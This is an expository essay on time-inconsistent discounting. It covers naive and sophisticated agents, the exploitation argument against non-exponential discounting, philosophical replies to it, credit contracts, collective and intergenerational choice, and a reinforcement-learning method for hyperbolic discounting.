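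Designing a project for such an agent is nevertheless easier in one respect. If the agent would follow a route in a larger graph, it would also follow that route with every alternative removed, so the designer needs to consider only single routes and can find the best one quickly. Bob, the naive student, needed the option of working evenly even though he never carried it out, but a sophisticated student gains nothing from such an option.

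### Who saves more?

Economists have also asked whether awareness of present bias would make people save more. In *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?* (2024), Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper compared naive and sophisticated agents who each spend a fixed sum over a lifetime. The answer depends on θ, a measure of how much a person dislikes uneven consumption over time. At every age, the sophisticated agent saves at least as large a share of its wealth as the naive one if θ is above 1, and at most as large a share if θ is below 1. At θ = 1 they save the same share, as Pollak found in 1968. These results hold for every discount function, whether the agent is biased towards the present or the future.

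An agent that expects its later selves to divide its savings badly has a reason to save less, because each unit saved will do less good, and a reason to save more, because some later dates will be left poorer. The second reason outweighs the first when θ is above 1, and the two cancel out at θ = 1.

The effect can be small. With three dates, no interest and β = 1/2, the naive agent saves 33.3 per cent of its wealth at the first date if θ is 1/2, and the sophisticated agent saves 31.0 per cent. If θ is 2, the naive agent saves 58.6 per cent and the sophisticated agent 58.9 per cent. Groneck and colleagues find larger differences in longer models with plausible values of θ. But the rule fails when future wages are uncertain or people can't borrow freely. These conditions are common, so the result is weak evidence that a campaign to make people aware of their bias would raise saving.

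### Learning programs that discount hyperbolically

Most reinforcement-learning programs discount exponentially and can use the same rule for acting at every step. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, show that with other discount functions the best rule generally depends on how much time has passed. Since hyperbolic weights fall more slowly at longer delays, a program that keeps its original objective must become more patient over time.

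An earlier method, which William Fedus and colleagues published in 2019, did not allow for this. Because hyperbolic weights are an average of exponential ones, the program learned the value of each action under several discount factors and then averaged the results. It averaged them the same way at every step, so in effect it restarted its discounting each time, much as a naive agent does.

Moghimi and colleagues change the average over time, multiplying the initial weight of each discount factor γ by γ^t after t steps. If a program starts with equal weights on 0.5 and 0.99, then after ten steps 99.9 per cent of the weight is on 0.99. They compared the two methods on 50 Atari games, with three training runs per game. The new method did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18 per cent and a mean of 40 per cent. It also did considerably better than a version of the old method that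 could observe the time, so access to the time does not fully explain the gain.

This method commits the agent to the first self's plan without resolving the conflict among selves. Moghimi and colleagues say the plan is optimal "under the assumption of pre-commitment". Their program ties its hyperbolic weights to dates counted from the start of the game, like the saver who keeps the weights set at age 20, so its later weights are only its first ones rescaled. In the three-path example, such a program would take the path worth 9, because it would never use the second self's weights. A designer can arrange this by setting the program's objective for the whole game. A person whose weights do shift would need a commitment device or the capacity for resolute choice, which means carrying out a plan because one adopted it.

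The Atari results are also limited evidence that consistency itself helps, because some of the improvement may come from greater patience. The new program grows more patient during a game, while the old one applies the same steep early discounting at every step, and a game's score counts late points as much as early ones.

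## Is time inconsistency irrational? The exploitation argument

Present bias can lead someone to put off a small task for a year or to waste their only ticket on the worst film. Such losses don't prove that the person is irrational, because a steep exponential discounter can lose just as much. The main case against time inconsistency, the exploitation argument, concerns a special kind of loss, which the agent would rather have avoided at every point along the way. It has three premises:

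1. If an agent's weights depend only on delay and are not exponential, its ranking of some pair of dated rewards will reverse as time passes.
2. An agent whose ranking reverses will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off at some times and better off at none.
3. Preferences that lead an agent to accept such a series are irrational.

If all three premises are true, a rational agent whose weights depend only on delay must discount exponentially or not at all. The first premise is Strotz's theorem, so the dispute is about the other two and about whether a rational agent's weights must depend only on delay.

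### Alice's trades

Ahmed illustrates the second premise with a deliberately extreme example. On Monday, Alice gives Thursday's well-being 0.8 times the weight of Wednesday's, but on Tuesday she gives it only 0.2 times the weight. Her weights are time-invariant because, on any day, she treats a one-day delay starting tomorrow as far worse than one starting the day after.

Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday a trader offers her 30 extra units on Thursday for 20 of her Wednesday units. She counts the 30 as 24, so she accepts. On Tuesday the trader offers her 10 extra units on Wednesday for 40 of her Thursday units. She now counts the 40 as 8, so she accepts again. She ends up with 50 units on each day, and the trader has gained 10 on each.

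The table shows how Alice values every possible outcome, with Wednesday's weight set to 1.

| Trades accepted | Wednesday | Thursday | Value on Monday | Value on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 60 | 108 | 72 |
| Monday's only | 40 | 90 | 112 | 58 |
| Tuesday's only | 70 | 20 | 86 | 74 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 90 | 60 |

On both Monday and Tuesday, Alice would rather make neither trade than both. Yet she makes both, even if she knows in advance that they will be offered. On Monday she can predict that she will accept Tuesday's trade whatever she does now, because it will raise her total from 58 to 60 if she has made Monday's trade and from 72 to 74 if she hasn't. So on Monday she is choosing between making both trades, worth 90, and making only Tuesday's, worth 86, and she accepts Monday's trade. Keeping 60 and 60 would be worth 108, but she could get that only by binding herself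 in advance to refuse Tuesday's trade.

This result depends on the trader making the Tuesday offer whether or not Alice accepts on Monday. If the offer required her to have accepted on Monday, a sophisticated Alice would refuse on Monday and keep her 60 and 60, while a naive Alice would still lose. To exploit someone with foresight, the trader must therefore convince them that the later offer will come whatever they do.

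Ahmed proves that for any agent whose discount weights are time-invariant but not exponential, some series of trades will exploit that agent. Exponential discounters cannot be exploited this way. Given the same offers, someone who multiplies value by 0.8 for each day of delay accepts Monday's trade, refuses Tuesday's and ends up with 40 and 90. Someone who multiplies it by 0.2 refuses Monday's trade, accepts Tuesday's and ends up with 70 and 20.

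That second person has a total of only 90 units, to Alice's 100. So the objection to exploitation can't be that it reduces total well-being, as Podgorski also points out. Anyone who objects to lower totals should also object to exponential discounting. But the steep exponential discounter at least gets the better Wednesday they wanted, while Alice gets nothing in return for her loss.

### Parfit's defence of discounting

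Ahmed uses this argument against what he considers the best justification for pure time preference, which Derek Parfit gave in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit thought two relations give people a special reason to care about their own future. Connectedness is the number of direct psychological links between a person at two times, such as a memory of an experience, a lasting belief, or an intention the person later carries out. Continuity is an unbroken chain of strong connectedness from one day to the next. A woman of seventy may have few direct links to herself at ten, but she is fully continuous with that child.

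Connectedness, unlike continuity, comes in degrees and usually weakens over time. Parfit concluded that people may rationally care less about their more distant future, because "one of the grounds for caring will hold to a lesser degree". This would answer the charge that discounting is arbitrary, since the person would be responding to weaker connectedness and not to the date itself.

Ahmed replies that fading links would produce the kind of discounting that a trader can exploit. Suppose each link has a constant chance of breaking each day. Connectedness would fall exponentially if that chance were the same for every link, but character traits generally outlast memories of everyday events. In Ahmed's example, Alice loses half of her memory links and a fifth of her character links each day, and the two kinds start with equal weight. Her connectedness is 65 per cent after one day, 44.5 per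 cent after two and about 32 per cent after three. The second day's level is 0.68 of the first day's, while the third day's is 0.72 of the second's. As the delay grows, character links make up more of those that survive, so this ratio climbs towards 0.8.

Alice doesn't become more patient with age, because she forms new short-lived memories every day. Each morning she looks ahead from a new mixture of durable and fragile links, so the weight she gives a reward depends only on how far away it is (time invariance). On Monday, a trader could offer her 100 Thursday units for 70 of her Wednesday units. On Tuesday, the trader could buy back the 100 Thursday units for 69 Wednesday units. She would lose one Wednesday unit and gain nothing, though she would lose much less than in the first example.

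Adding continuity doesn't solve the problem. If Alice gives it a fixed weight, it acts like a link that never breaks, which makes the mixture even more uneven. If she treats it as a condition for caring at all, connectedness alone determines her weights for as long as she lives. She could instead discount by the probability that continuity will last, which may well fall exponentially. But this is ordinary discounting for uncertainty, which gives her no reason to discount a future she is sure to reach.

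Ahmed argues that Parfit's theory is about how people ought to care, so it should also apply to someone who knows how fast their psychological links fade. This is a reply to a possible objection that nobody knows these rates, so people could reasonably assume a single exponential rate. In any case, Alice needs to know only that some kinds of link last longer than others. The same calculation applies to the theory that decisions combine the outputs of a patient mental system and an impatient one, because the average of two exponential discount functions with different rates is not exponential.

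Podgorski considers this mathematics unnecessary, because there is no reason to expect psychological links to fade at a constant rate. An illness can speed up the loss, and someone facing a week of severe hormonal disruption may have closer links to their self next month than to their self next week. He also doubts that weaker links justify caring less about pain. In his example, Jekyll needs a painful operation and a pill that will remove his memories and change his personality for a day. The operation will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill, or two hours if he has it afterwards, while the pill is affecting him. On Parfit's view, Jekyll has some reason to choose the longer operation, since he has only weak links to the person who will suffer. Podgorski thinks Jekyll should clearly choose the shorter one.

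The philosopher Jeff McMahan used a different case to support discounting of this kind. A twenty-year-old will die within five years unless they accept a treatment that erases their memory and transforms their character, but gives them about sixty good years. McMahan expects most people to doubt that accepting is rational. Podgorski doesn't share this reaction, and suggests that people who do may be favouring their current projects and relationships, which would explain their reluctance without any discounting of later pleasure. Jekyll's case seems the better test, because it involves only an amount of pain and doesn't affect his lasting projects.

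### The gap between stationarity and reversal

Someone can violate stationarity without ever changing their mind, and Callender points out that no trader can exploit a person who sticks to their earlier choices.

Callender also finds little reason to value stationarity for its own sake. A person might prefer a menu of fish, vegetables and fish to one of vegetables, fish and vegetables. But if they are having fish the day before the menu starts, they might prefer the second, because they dislike eating the same dish two days running. That violates stationarity but hardly seems irrational.

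To show that non-exponential discounting is irrational in itself, one must therefore argue that rationality requires time invariance, the condition under which violating stationarity leads to a preference reversal. Without that requirement, a person can discount non-exponentially and still avoid exploitation by becoming more patient at the right rate, like the saver who keeps the weights set at age 20.

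Ahmed thinks such an escape would be hard to justify. He asks why the length of time Alice has already lived should affect how much she cares about her well-being ten days from now. Podgorski replies that someone who rejects the requirement doesn't have to say that it should. They can hold that rationality permits growing more patient without demanding it. Podgorski also credits the philosopher Richard Pettigrew with an example in which the date plays no part. A person who expects to change less between Monday and Tuesday than between Friday and Saturday could, on Parfit's view, be more patient on Monday than on Friday.

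Callender then constructs what he considers the best case for the exponential standard. It supports time invariance on the grounds that valuing something more or less merely because of its calendar date is arbitrary, and time consistency on the grounds that inconsistent agents are open to exploitation. Together the two conditions imply stationarity, which, combined with the usual axioms of utility theory, implies exponential discounting.

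Callender rejects both supports. He argues against time consistency on the grounds that people change. Someone who explains that they bought a bright orange car because they wanted one ten years ago seems strange rather than rational. The definition of time consistency used here sets aside new information but not changes of taste, so changes of taste remain a problem for it. One could require consistency only in ultimate preferences, such as a wish for whichever ice cream one will enjoy most at the time. Callender objects that researchers could then redescribe almost any change of mind as consistent, which would make the requirement impossible to test.

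Callender argues against the appeal to arbitrariness by pointing out that other changes always accompany the passage of time. People age, their capacity for enjoyment changes and they come closer to death, which are all good reasons to value later things differently. To isolate a preference about time alone, we would have to imagine a world without such changes, and he doubts that its inhabitants' preferences would tell us how to discount in ours. He adds that steep hyperbolic discounting may be the best policy for people whose food, shelter and survival are uncertain. If so, it makes more sense to ask why they live in such conditions than to try to correct their preferences.

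### Is there a stable position between neutrality and permissiveness?

Greene argues in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* that the appeal to arbitrariness has a more basic problem. The philosophers who made this argument, including Sidgwick and Rawls, concluded that people should not discount well-being at all, so their argument would rule out the exponential discounting it is being used to defend. Sidgwick and Rawls were also writing about when good things happen, whereas time invariance concerns when the agent chooses.

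Greene therefore sees only two defensible positions. If a preference can be irrational because of its content, people should be temporally neutral. If preferences can be criticized only for being inconsistent with each other, non-exponential discounting is permissible too, because changing a preference between Monday and Tuesday is not inconsistent in the way that holding two conflicting preferences on Monday is. Greene suggests that economists adopted the exponential standard as a compromise. They disliked discounting as much as Jevons had, but their methods no longer let them criticize the content of preferences, so they criticized only the discounting they could call inconsistent.

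Greene, who favours neutrality, answers Callender's point that preferences about time are never pure. He compares a time preference to choosing a fish and chip shop because it is more likely to cause food poisoning. That preference would be irrational even if the shop were also cheaper. Likewise, someone may choose one cookie now over two tomorrow partly because tomorrow's are less certain and partly because the one cookie comes sooner. A critic can accept the first reason and reject the second. Smartt (2023), in *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting*, adds that people can give a legitimate reason too much weight, as when someone greatly overestimates how unpleasant waiting will be.

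Smartt also argues that a requirement can hold even if researchers can't easily test it. He borrows a case from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular, but Maurice can defend them by saying that staying at home is cowardly only if he has turned down a mountaineering trip, so staying at home counts as two different options. Anyone with circular preferences could try a defence like this, yet few philosophers conclude that circular preferences are rational. Whether Maurice cares about the distinction doesn't depend on whether an observer can tell.

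This is a good defence of neutrality as a requirement, but experimenters still can't separate impatience from doubts about being paid. Greene accepts this part of Callender's case.

Callender later derived the exponential standard another way in *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, by dividing neutrality into two claims. The first is that it shouldn't matter whether an event is past, present or future. This implies time consistency, because the ranking of two dated rewards must then stay the same as the present moves towards them. The second is that an event's calendar date shouldn't matter. This implies time invariance, because the ranking must stay the same if the rewards and the moment of choice all move by the same number of days. Together, the claims imply exponential discounting but allow any discount rate, including zero.

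A positive discount rate is compatible with both claims because an exponential discounter's relative weights depend only on the interval between two rewards. Ruling out a positive rate requires a stricter kind of neutrality, on which the interval doesn't matter either. According to the paper, defending this stricter neutrality would probably mean giving up Hume's view that no preference is irrational on its own.

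The derivation is valid, but it is hard to see why anyone would accept only the weaker kind of neutrality. If it is arbitrary to care that a pleasure is near, or that it falls in 2035, it seems just as arbitrary to care that one pleasure comes a year before another.

The philosopher Katie Steele takes a simpler approach, which the derivation paper also describes as attractive. Strotz's birthday champagne can count as a different good from champagne on other days. Reasons tied to dates then become part of the reward instead of the discounting, and one can assume that any remaining time preference is time invariant. This isolates the people who change their minds merely because a reward has come closer. It doesn't explain why they are irrational, so the exponential standard still depends on the claim that a rational agent can't be open to exploitation.

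### Must a rational agent be safe from exploitation?

Exploiting Alice requires someone who knows when her preferences will change and what prices she will then accept. Callender argues that she may have good reason to think she will never meet such a person. He also notes that a small departure from exponential weights may never matter. An agent with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.24 is exploitable in principle, unlike one with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, but the two could easily live identical lives.

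Defenders can reply that the trades only reveal a fault in Alice's preferences, which would exist even if no trader ever appeared. They then have to say what the fault is. According to Podgorski, Pettigrew holds that exploitation would reveal a fault if different preferences would have served Alice better by the standards of all her actual selves, whatever offers she received. No such preferences exist. For example, a temporally neutral Alice would refuse Tuesday's trade. If that were the only offer she ever received, refusing would leave her with an outcome that the actual Alice values at 72 on Tuesday, while accepting would give her one valued at 74.

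Isaac Levi and Brian Hedden argue that Alice loses money because she never controls both choices at once. On Monday she would like to accept the first offer and refuse the second, for a value of 112. On Tuesday she would like to have refused the first and accepted the second, for a value of 74. Each time, she makes the better choice available to her. Two people who take turns managing a shared account could lose money in the same way without either being irrational.

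Hedden draws a more general conclusion, called time-slice rationality, that the requirements of rationality apply only to an agent at a single time. He gives two arguments for it. The first starts from the common view that how rational people are depends on their own perspective, so two people with the same beliefs and desires are equally rational, whatever is true outside their awareness. Alice's desires on Tuesday are no more part of her perspective on Monday than another person's desires are. The second uses a machine that scans a traveller's body, destroys it and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Philosophers disagree about whether the copy is the same person. If rationality required people to keep the same preferences over time, we would have to settle that question before judging whether a copy with new preferences was rational. Hedden thinks we can judge whether the traveller and the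 copy are rational without settling it.

If Hedden is right, the exploitation argument fails, because Alice's preferences are coherent on each day. Many philosophers reject his view, but an opponent who accepts rational requirements over time still has to explain why those requirements don't forbid too much. Someone who prefers apples on Monday and oranges on Tuesday will also pay to swap an orange for an apple on Monday and pay to swap it back on Tuesday. Someone who cares most about a career when young and most about family after having a child might likewise pay to make a larger change and later pay to undo it. Few people think it is irrational to change one's priorities after becoming a parent.

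Alice's case does seem different, because her attitude to the future never changes. She always cares far more about tomorrow than about the day after, and her choices conflict only because a different day becomes tomorrow. Podgorski builds a new version of the argument on this difference and calls it Kantian. He suggests that having a time preference commits a person to endorsing the same attitude in their future selves, and that it is irrational to endorse a set of attitudes that would make one exploitable. The fault would then lie in what Alice endorses on Monday, so the argument is compatible with Hedden's view. It also doesn't imply that the new parent is irrational, since a young person absorbed in a career needn't endorse the priorities they will have later.

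Podgorski admits that he can't yet say what it means to endorse an attitude. It can't mean believing that the attitude is rational, because Alice might have good evidence for that belief, such as a thoughtful expert's testimony, even if the belief is false. It also can't mean wanting to have the attitude later, because on Monday Alice wants her Tuesday self to give Thursday a weight of 0.8 and would gladly prevent the drop to 0.2. This second problem looks serious, because people who foresee their own present bias typically disapprove of their later impatience.

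Podgorski concludes that the exploitation argument faces serious difficulties in its usual form, and that the Kantian version is the most promising but incomplete. That seems fair. Alice's preferences put her at a practical disadvantage, which she recognises on both days, but nobody has identified a requirement of rationality that her preferences violate and ordinary changes of mind do not.

### Who would make the offers?

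How much this harms people like Alice in practice depends on whether anyone can exploit them. Ahmed's trader has to quote very different prices on the two days. On Monday Alice pays two-thirds of a Wednesday unit for each Thursday unit, and on Tuesday she gets only a quarter of a Wednesday unit for each Thursday unit she sells. If competing traders offered her the same price on both days, every trade would exchange things of equal market value. She might regret her trades, but she could not end up with fewer units of one kind without having more of the other.

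Competition doesn't protect people from contracts designed around their mistaken expectations. Ahmed mentions annual gym memberships, which many people buy and then hardly use, although the researchers who studied them suggested overconfidence only as a possible cause. In a 2010 model of credit markets by the economists Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi, competing lenders offer good terms for early repayment and large penalties for falling behind. Borrowers who underestimate their present bias sign up expecting to repay early, then repay late and pay the penalty.

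*Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) shows that contracts of this kind can arise without any time inconsistency. In its model, the borrower's discount factor varies at random from one period to the next, and the borrower plans what to do for each possible value and then does it. Suppose the factor is 0.4 three-quarters of the time and 0.9 otherwise. Offered a reward of 50 now or 100 in the next period, the borrower usually takes the 50. Offered the same choice for a later date, the borrower always prefers the 100, which is worth 52.5 at the average factor of 0.525. The borrower's preference can change when that date arrives because they have now learned how impatient they are, although the change looks like a preference reversal.

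In one version of the model, the borrower expects to be patient some of the time but is always impatient, and the lenders know this. They offer generous terms for putting off consumption and worse terms for consuming early. The borrower signs partly because of the generous option but never uses it. As the borrower's confidence in their future patience approaches certainty, their behaviour approaches that of a fully naive agent with present bias. Overestimating their patience leaves the borrower worse off, but the lenders, unlike Alice's trader, only break even, because competition forces them to give back any gain from the worse terms through other parts of the contract.

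Borrowers who judge their own patience correctly also get worse terms for early consumption. In a three-period example, the discount factor in the second period is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. A borrower who turns out to be impatient receives consumption with a present value of 3.10, 13 per cent less than the 3.57 received by one who turns out to be patient. The borrower accepts this in advance because consumption matters more to them overall if they turn out to be patient, so they want the contract to provide more in that case. A regulator who knew no more about the borrower's patience than the lenders do could not improve on the result.

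A penalty for consuming early is therefore weak evidence that a lender is exploiting anyone, though a large penalty for a slight difference in behaviour is somewhat better evidence. The terms change gradually when borrowers judge their own patience correctly and it can take many values, but they can jump when borrowers overestimate their patience. Chatterjee and Garrett offer a theory and no data on actual loans, so we can't tell from their work how many real contracts fit either description.

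The two models also imply different harms. Heidhues and Kőszegi judge the outcome by the preferences of a long-run self without present bias, and find that borrowers borrow too much and repay too late. Chatterjee and Garrett judge it by the discount factors borrowers turn out to have, and often find that borrowers consume too late.

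## How reasonable aims can produce time inconsistency

Few people would defend Alice's steep preference for tomorrow for its own sake, but an agent's weights can shift in much the same way because it cares about its own future well-being or gives every member of a group an equal say. An agent may also seem to change its mind while its aims stay the same, because it has learned something or because other people have already acted on its plan.

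### Caring about future well-being

Suppose someone has won a holiday that starts in two weeks. Under exponential discounting, a week from now the value they place on their future will already include the holiday, discounted by one week. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) ask whether the winner takes this into account today. A winner who thinks of next week only as a week without a holiday treats their later self as short-sighted, although that self will look ahead just as they do now. Exponential discounting can also be interpreted without this flaw, if the winner cares directly about their well-being next week and about later weeks only because those weeks affect it. Galperti and Strulovici compare this to grandparents who care about a grandchild's happiness only because it makes the child's parents happy.

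They use "well-being" to mean a person's overall value at a given date, which combines the reward at that moment with concern for well-being at later dates. They think a fully forward-looking agent should care directly about its well-being at every later date, and they prove that such an agent is time-inconsistent if its preferences are time-invariant.

A three-day example shows why. Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the rewards on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, with none afterwards. The agent weights the next day's well-being by 0.45 and the following day's by 0.2025.

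- Wednesday's well-being is r₃.
- Tuesday's well-being is r₂ + 0.45r₃.
- Monday's well-being is r₁ + 0.45(r₂ + 0.45r₃) + 0.2025r₃, which equals r₁ + 0.45r₂ + 0.405r₃.

Wednesday's reward affects Monday's well-being both directly and through Tuesday's well-being. On Monday the agent therefore gives Wednesday's reward 0.9 times the weight of Tuesday's reward, but on Tuesday it gives Wednesday's reward only 0.45 times the weight. If the agent can choose between 10 on Tuesday and 15 on Wednesday, it values them on Monday at 4.5 and 6.1, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday it values them at 10 and 6.75, so it takes the 10.

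The general proof uses a choice between saving and spending. Suppose that on Tuesday the agent is indifferent between them, because saving's loss of reward that day balances its gain in later well-being. On Monday, an agent that cares directly about later well-being, as well as about Tuesday's well-being, counts that gain twice and strictly prefers to save. A time-consistent agent would be indifferent on Monday too. Consistency therefore requires Monday's well-being to depend only on Monday's reward and Tuesday's well-being.

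Galperti and Strulovici then give well-being t steps away a weight of γα^t. Their γ is a constant multiplier that they interpret as the vividness of future well-being, not the discount factor. A reward t steps away can affect present well-being directly or through any selection of the t − 1 dates in between. A route through k of those dates contributes γ^(k+1)α^t, and adding up all the routes gives

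γ(1 + γ)^(t−1)α^t = βδ^t, with β = γ/(1 + γ) and δ = (1 + γ)α.

These are exactly the quasi-hyperbolic weights. Conversely, given β and δ, we can recover γ = β/(1 − β) and α = (1 − β)δ. If β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, then γ = 1 and α = 0.45, as in the three-day example. Every route to a reward t steps away then contributes 0.45^t.

| Steps away | Weight on well-being | Number of routes | Weight on reward (βδ^t) |
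|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.2025 | 2 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.0911 | 4 | 0.3645 |
| 10 | 0.00034 | 512 | 0.174 |

An agent of this kind discounts well-being much more steeply than its choices between rewards suggest. The estimates that David Laibson and colleagues published in 2007, β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, give an α of only 0.285.

If the future has a last date, δ can exceed 1. With γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, β is 0.6 and δ is 1.25, so an unpleasant medical procedure worth −10 counts as −10 today, −7.5 tomorrow, −9.4 the day after and −11.7 a day later. Galperti and Strulovici use this to explain why people like to get dreaded events over with. With these numbers, however, each day the patient would rather have the procedure the next day, so a naive patient would put it off until the last possible day. The patient wants it today only when βδ is above 1.

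One objection is that the agent counts the same reward several times. If looking forward to a holiday is pleasant, that pleasure is a reward on the day the person feels it. Galperti and Strulovici distinguish their idea from such feelings and say that the agent cares about the future as such. But then it is unclear why, on Monday, the agent should value Tuesday's concern for Wednesday in addition to valuing Wednesday itself. An exponential discounter already cares directly about the reward at every date. It neglects its later selves only if it ought to care about their well-being rather than their reward.

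The result also depends on time invariance. An agent could keep Monday's weights all week, like the saver who keeps the weights set at age 20, and never change its plan. But on Tuesday it would be acting partly for Monday's well-being, which is already in the past, and Galperti and Strulovici's theory does not cover concern for past well-being.

We also cannot tell from an agent's choices whether it has this concern for its future, because quasi-hyperbolic weights lead to the same behaviour whether they come from concern for future well-being or from a plain preference for the present. Galperti and Strulovici therefore offer a more flattering explanation of present bias, but no evidence that it is the right one for actual people.

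### Groups that average their members' preferences

Suppose two people share every reward and choose by the average of their discounted values. One has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.5. They can take 10 now or 14 at the next step. The 14 is worth 12.6 to the patient member and 7 to the impatient one, an average of 9.8, so the group takes the 10.

If both rewards are nine steps further away, the group prefers to wait for the 14, which has an average value of 2.45, compared with 1.95 for the 10. The impatient member now gives the earlier reward a weight of only about 0.002, compared with 0.387 for the patient member, so the patient member's preference determines the group's choice. Once the nine steps have passed, the two have equal influence again and the group takes the 10, even though neither member has changed their mind.

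A larger group can reproduce hyperbolic discounting exactly. If its members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward t steps away is 1/(1 + t). Jackson and Yariv give this example in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011). They also prove that when members have the same tastes but different discount factors, any weighted average of their utilities is present-biased if at least two members have positive weight. A researcher who estimates one set of preferences for a whole population may therefore find present bias even if no individual has it.

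If a group tries to avoid the problem by discounting at a compromise factor, such as 0.7, it can reject a change that both its members want. For example, a change might bring 48 more now, 140 less at the next step and 100 more at the step after. Its value is 48 − 140γ + 100γ², where γ is the discount factor. That is 3 for each member, one discounting at 0.9 and the other at 0.5, but −1 for the group at 0.7.

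Jackson and Yariv's main theorem, which they published in a journal in 2015, generalises this conflict. Its assumptions are:

- All members share one stream of consumption, and each discounts exponentially. Their discount factors may differ, and so may the rewards they get from a given amount of consumption.
- A smooth numerical function represents the group's ranking of streams.
- The group respects unanimity, so it never goes against a preference that all its members share.
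- The group is time-consistent, which for Jackson and Yariv includes stationarity.

Under these assumptions, the group must discount exponentially with the discount factor of one of its members. If no two members have the same discount factor, that member's preferences alone determine every choice. This dictator can differ from group to group. If everyone has the same discount factor, the group can average their tastes.

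Majority voting doesn't help either, because the group's preferences can form a cycle. In an example adapted from Jackson and Yariv, three voters have discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Rewards at three steps | Value at factor 0 | Value at factor 0.5 | Value at factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

The voters with factors 0 and 1 prefer B to A, those with 0 and 0.5 prefer C to B, and those with 0.5 and 1 prefer A to C.

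### A group that keeps to its plan

In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, Millner and Heal (2016) reply that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines stationarity with time invariance. A group that averages its members' preferences can't satisfy stationarity, but it can still keep to its plans by changing its members' weights over time. Like Moghimi and colleagues' learning program, it must multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor at every step.

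The two members of the group start with weights of 50 per cent each. After nine steps, the weights are in the ratio 0.9⁹ to 0.5⁹, or 99.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The group then values the 14 at 12.6 and waits, as it planned.

This looks unfair to the impatient member, who ends up with almost no influence. Millner and Heal respond with an example in which a planner divides a fortune equally between twins, Ada and Bertha, on their sixtieth birthday. Ada is impatient and spends most of her share in ten years, while Bertha saves. A planner who ignored the past and gave the twins equal weight again at seventy would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would object that Ada has already had her share. A planner who counts both lives from the day of the inheritance, with fixed weights, leaves Bertha's savings alone. Millner and Heal prove that this approach leads to the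 same choices as shifting the weights.

The reply seems right for a fixed group whose members agreed on a starting date. A starting date is harder to find for a couple who never made a plan together, or for a committee whose membership changes.

Studies of groups, like studies of individuals, can mistake a failure of stationarity for time inconsistency. Jackson and Yariv asked participants to choose on behalf of others, whose discount factors the experimenters set by paying different amounts for tokens of different colours. Three-quarters of the participants showed a present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent met the study's standard of consistency. Millner and Heal point out that these were all single choices, so they tested only stationarity. A 2014 study by Adams and colleagues found that many households' spending fitted a model with shifting weights but not one with a single shared discount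 factor. Millner and Heal reinterpret this result as evidence that these households were time-consistent.

### Planners who serve overlapping generations

A government that cares about both living and unborn people faces a related problem. Suppose everyone lives for two periods and gives their own old age a weight of 0.5, while the government gives each later generation 0.9 times the weight of the one before. In the next period, the government can give 10 to the old or 7 to the young.

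The next step's old people are young today and discount their old age, so the government now values their reward of 10 at 5. The next step's young people are not yet born. The government multiplies their reward of 7 by a discount factor of 0.9 and values it at 6.3, so it plans to help the young. When the next step arrives, both groups are alive and the government discounts neither reward, so it helps the old instead.

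If the private and social discount factors were both 0.9, the government would value the two options at 9 and 6.3 today and would help the old, as planned. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, study a growth model of this kind with many overlapping generations. A government that adds up the discounted welfare of the living over their remaining lives and of the unborn over their whole lives is generally time-inconsistent unless its discount rate equals the private one. Some other social discount functions also avoid the problem, but the paper considers them unnatural. In its model, the government's weights on total consumption at later dates are a mixture of two exponential functions, like the weights of the two-person group.

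If every government takes its successors' behaviour into account, the model has a range of equilibria, each leading to a different long-run stock of capital. The outcome depends on what each government expects from the next, so foreseeing the conflict isn't enough to determine what a government should do.

Counting whole lives from birth would remove the inconsistency here too. In the two-period example, the government would keep the old people's weight at 0.5 and the young people's at 0.9 at the next step. Millner and Heal doubt that real governments do this. They imagine a country with enough oil to last for generations, where the citizens alive at any time decide how much to extract. Earlier citizens no longer have a vote, so each generation is likely to start from its own mixture of generous and selfish opinions. This may describe politics well, but it doesn't show that the dead should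 have no say.

### Not knowing how risky it is to wait

An agent with no impatience can have the same weights as the two-person group. Suppose it thinks that a promised reward has a constant chance of vanishing at each step, either 10 per cent or 50 per cent, and considers the two equally likely. A reward t steps away then arrives with probability (0.9^t + 0.5^t)/2. The agent chooses 10 now over 14 at the next step, but plans to wait for the 14 if both rewards are nine steps further away.

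Unlike the group, this agent still waits when the time comes. The reward has a 0.387 probability of lasting nine steps if the risk is 10 per cent, but only 0.002 if the risk is 50 per cent. If the reward does last that long, Bayes' rule makes the agent 99.5 per cent sure that the risk is 10 per cent. It therefore values the 14 at about 12.6 and prefers it to the 10.

The agent's beliefs shift by the same formula as the weights in Millner and Heal's consistent group. The inconsistent group changes its mind because it applies the original 50–50 average again after nine steps. Nothing has happened to make one member's preferences count for less, whereas the agent has evidence that one of the two risks is much less likely.

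Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves that an agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule is time-consistent only if, apart from the risk of not surviving, it discounts exponentially or not at all. The risk itself can follow any pattern, because the chance of surviving to date t, given survival to date k, is the original chance of reaching t divided by the original chance of reaching k. Updating therefore multiplies all the remaining weights by the same factor.

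An observer could still mistake this agent for an inconsistent one. Suppose after nine steps a stranger offers it 10 now or 14 at the next step. It has no evidence about the stranger's reliability, so it may take the 10 while still waiting for the original 14. The two choices look the same to the observer, but the promises carry different risks.

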